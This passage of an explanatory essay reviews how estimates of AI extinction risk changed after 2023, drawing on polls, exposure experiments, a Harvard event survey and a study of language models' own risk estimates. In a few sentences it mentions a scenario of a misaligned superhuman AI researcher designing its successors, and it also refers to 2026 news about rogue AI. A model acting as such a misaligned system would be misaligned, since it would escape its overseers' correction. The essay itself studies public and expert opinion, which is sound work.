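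Someone who adopts these dates instead of the panel's should greatly raise their estimate of near-term risk. If conditional risk stays at 6% and the chance of advanced AI by 2039 goes from 20% to 90%, the risk by 2039 rises from 1.2% to 5.4%. The risk by 2100 rises only from 4.8% to at most 6%.

Lifland and colleagues, however, treat conditional risk as changeable. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one design its successors would put people in an "extremely bad position". They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments took their advice, AI would arrive later than they predict.

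## Did attention raise the estimates?

Earlier expected dates for advanced AI can explain part of the rise in some estimates. But in 2023 many people also heard for the first time that well-known scientists took extinction from AI seriously. This publicity could have raised estimates without any new evidence, or it could have changed no one's estimate and only drawn more attention to people who were already worried.

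Attention can do at least four things, and only some of them change what anybody believes.

| What attention does | What changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| People consider a question they had ignored | Beliefs | Newcomers move, and people who already knew the arguments don't |
| Vivid events make extinction feel likelier | Beliefs, with little new evidence | Answers jump after an event, then drift back |
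| Colleagues' statements make it safe to voice an old worry | What people say | More scientists speak out, while answers given in private stay flat |
| Journalists choose worried scientists to quote | What the public hears | Alarming coverage, with no change in surveys of scientists |

The categories overlap a little. Hinton's statement that he is worried can make other people less embarrassed to say the same, and it also gives those who trust his judgment a reason to raise their own estimates.

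Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives some idea of how a vivid event can affect people's views of a risk. In January 2022, 43% of Britons told the polling company YouGov that nuclear war was one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. After the invasion, 61% said so. An invasion by a nuclear power is real evidence of nuclear risk, but the share had fallen to 55% by 2023, while the war was still going on.

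People who spoke up also faced criticism. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and questioned the motives behind them. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) called this close to reckless, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. Using commercial aviation as a guide, Price put a very crude ceiling on acceptable risk at about 1 in 10 million. By that standard, someone could sign the extinction statement or give another public warning without having a high estimate of the risk.

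### How much attention there was

News coverage of AI grew more than sixfold after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) gives a monthly average of 132 articles in the six months before the release and 842 afterward. The increase followed the same pattern as Google searches. Some outlets had barely covered AI before, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from those first six months.

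Most coverage wasn't about extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified Swedish articles by the kind of risk they argued about. After ChatGPT, articles on short-term risks increased most, while articles on long-term risks rose more modestly. Only 11 articles in the set were about long-term risk, compared with 32 that made no central argument about risk. These are small counts from one country, but they don't suggest that the press published only worried views.

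Google searches for existential risk from AI did jump in the spring of 2023, after GPT-4 and the open letters, and later fell back.

### Polls that kept the same wording

Several pollsters have asked the same question more than once. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports answers since December 2022 on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned or more excited. Monmouth University (2023) repeated a 2015 question about whether intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race.

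Two YouGov polls ask directly about extinction. *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asks Americans how worried they are that AI will wipe out humanity. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports the AI results from the British question about likely causes of extinction.

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports answers to an open-ended question. The group asks about 300 Americans at a time to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many mention AI.

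| Answer | Before or just after ChatGPT | 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, US) | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August) | 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence (Monmouth University, US) | 44% (2015) | 55% (early in the year) | |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, US) | | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
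| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, Britain) | 5% (2016), 7% (February 2022) | 17% | |
| AI named without prompting (Existential Risk Observatory, US) | 7% (December 2022) | 12% (April) | 15% (April 2024), 24% (December 2025), 34% (2026) |

Pew's figures show the clearest jump, with concern rising 14 points in under eight months. Concern then stayed within two points of that level for three years while AI improved greatly, so it did not closely track the technology. The question also covers any kind of concern, including concern about jobs and privacy.

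YouGov's question to Americans about the end of the human race is more relevant, and the answers show no rise in concern during 2023. YouGov first asked it twelve days after the letter calling for a pause. Concern fell three points between the April and November polls, even though Hinton left Google and the extinction statement was published in that period. It was down to 36% by December 2024 (MarketingProfs) and recovered to 43% the following June (YouGov, 2025). Without a reading from before ChatGPT, though, we can't tell whether concern had already jumped by April 2023. Monmouth's 11-point rise would fit such a jump, but its two readings are eight years apart.

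In Britain, the share choosing AI as a cause of human extinction more than doubled in about 15 months, while no other cause gained. But Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect extinction in their own lifetime. Respondents could pick only three causes, so the question measures how AI ranks against other dangers. AI could rise in that ranking without anyone thinking the total danger had grown. Americans gave a similar answer in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where 16% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war.

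The open-ended question is the best test of whether people had begun to think about something they used to ignore, because it gives them no list to remind them of it. The rise from 7% to 12% over the winter when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out is a little more than two standard errors, so it is probably real. The three-point change the next year could easily be chance. The largest increase came in 2026, which the Observatory tentatively attributes to faster AI progress and news about rogue AI that summer. It calls its method rough and doesn't think the 34% means much by itself.

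### What Americans thought of the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,407 American adults on June 2 and 3, 2023, just after the extinction statement came out. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up on why people disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while many others thought different threats were more urgent, so those who disagreed didn't necessarily think extinction was impossible.

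The poll also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. Taken at face value, the typical American's estimate was three times the typical AI researcher's.

That comparison isn't fair, though, because the public's answers depend so much on the format. In an earlier survey with verbal answer options, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66% of adults considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". If nobody changed their mind between the two surveys, at least 16% of adults would have to think that a probability of 15% or more is "not at all likely". The experiment with lightning deaths exposed the same weakness.

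Daily worry is easier to compare because Rethink Priorities had also asked about it in April. That month, 71% of adults worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" or less. In June, after Hinton's warnings and the statement, 68% did. A randomly chosen person from the June survey had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no difference.

People can apparently believe in the danger and carry on as before. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters in a poll called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. It's hard to know what "likely" means to voters who call extinction likely but don't list AI as a top issue.

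### What happens when people read the warnings

Experiments can test directly whether exposure to news about AI risk changes people's estimates. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI risk, with 50 people per item, and asked them before and after to estimate the probability of human extinction. The mean estimate rose for every item. The largest increase, 11 points, followed Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, which called for shutting down AI development. A Fox News article about Hinton produced one of the smallest increases, about 4 points.

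These are big effects for a single article or video, but the study had no control group. People who see the same question again right after a warning about AI can guess what the researchers hope to find. The study also measured only the immediate effect.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used a stronger design in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, they randomly assigned a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, to see five headlines about extinction, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale.

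Rating AI as more able to cause a catastrophe isn't quite the same as giving a catastrophe a higher probability. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines reduced concern about present harms, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who shared that worry with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors.

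### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a live event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

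| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

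The pattern across the table is what one would expect if attention works by introducing people to new arguments, though the fall among experts comes from two people. The participants also chose to attend an event about AI existential risk, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Newcomers may just be more inclined to agree with whoever spoke last.

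### Does knowledge cause concern, or concern cause knowledge?

In Field's survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. For example, 15% of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew the concept less well.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, the publicity of 2023 should have raised experts' estimates as they read the research. Alternatively, people may learn the vocabulary because they are already worried.

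The correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. A few safety researchers, who know the terms and tend to be concerned about the risks, could produce much of that correlation. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, so interest in the subject probably also affected who took part. One could also reverse the argument, because the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, yet few people would conclude that concern about AI comes from not knowing enough machine learning.

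Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read a randomly chosen passage, such as Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With four passages and only 87 people continuing past the reading, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took under five minutes, too little time for participants to learn much.

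Longer exposure to the arguments hasn't persuaded skeptics much more than brief exposure has. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study spent a median of 80 hours on the project and hardly changed their estimates, and Bengio read a draft of Russell's book years before it affected him. At Harvard, the attendees who knew the arguments well arrived with estimates similar to everyone else's, although that audience was too unusual for this to be strong evidence.

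Among experts, then, worrying about AI catastrophe probably leads people to study the subject at least as much as studying it makes them worry. Members of the public who are new to the subject do seem to become more worried when they hear the arguments that AI is dangerous, at least for a few minutes.

### How published figures travel

An estimate can also spread without anyone reconsidering the evidence. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set his figure beside Hinton's 10% to 20%, up to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hinton's range already allows for the opinions of less worried colleagues, and it now lends support to other people's figures, so these are not four separate measurements of one thing, though a reader could easily take them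 that way.

Survey figures can lose detail when they are repeated. Field writes that roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the figure was 38%, and it covered those who gave 10% *or more*. The difference matters because so many people answer exactly 10%.

Language models are an extreme case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 researcher survey. The median answer was 10%. Nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while nine in ten researchers had answered between 0% and 70%. In their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources 18% of the time.

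Kauk concludes that the chatbots' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. That can't fully explain the answers, since they were higher for more expensive models, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Even so, someone who asks several chatbots will find agreement that doesn't exist among researchers. If they publish the answer, the next model may be trained on it.

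### Why the researchers' median could stay at 5%

Researchers who had never thought about extinction still had to enter a number in the 2022 survey, so the unchanged 5% estimate can't show whether more researchers were thinking about the subject by 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended question can detect that kind of change, and its results showed an increase among the public.

The researcher surveys are better evidence about whether a year of warnings changed the answers people gave after thinking about the question. The Observatory's seven news items raised estimates by about 7.5 points on average. If half the researchers had seen something similar for the first time in 2023, and the effect had lasted, the mean for all researchers should have risen by almost four points. Answers to the two repeated extinction questions make a rise of more than about three points unlikely.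 So either the effect wears off, or researchers are harder to persuade than the public, or most of them had already heard the arguments.

Hundreds of scientists signed warnings in 2023, but researchers' answers to the questionnaire hardly changed. This also fits the idea that public statements made it safer for scientists to voice a worry they already had.
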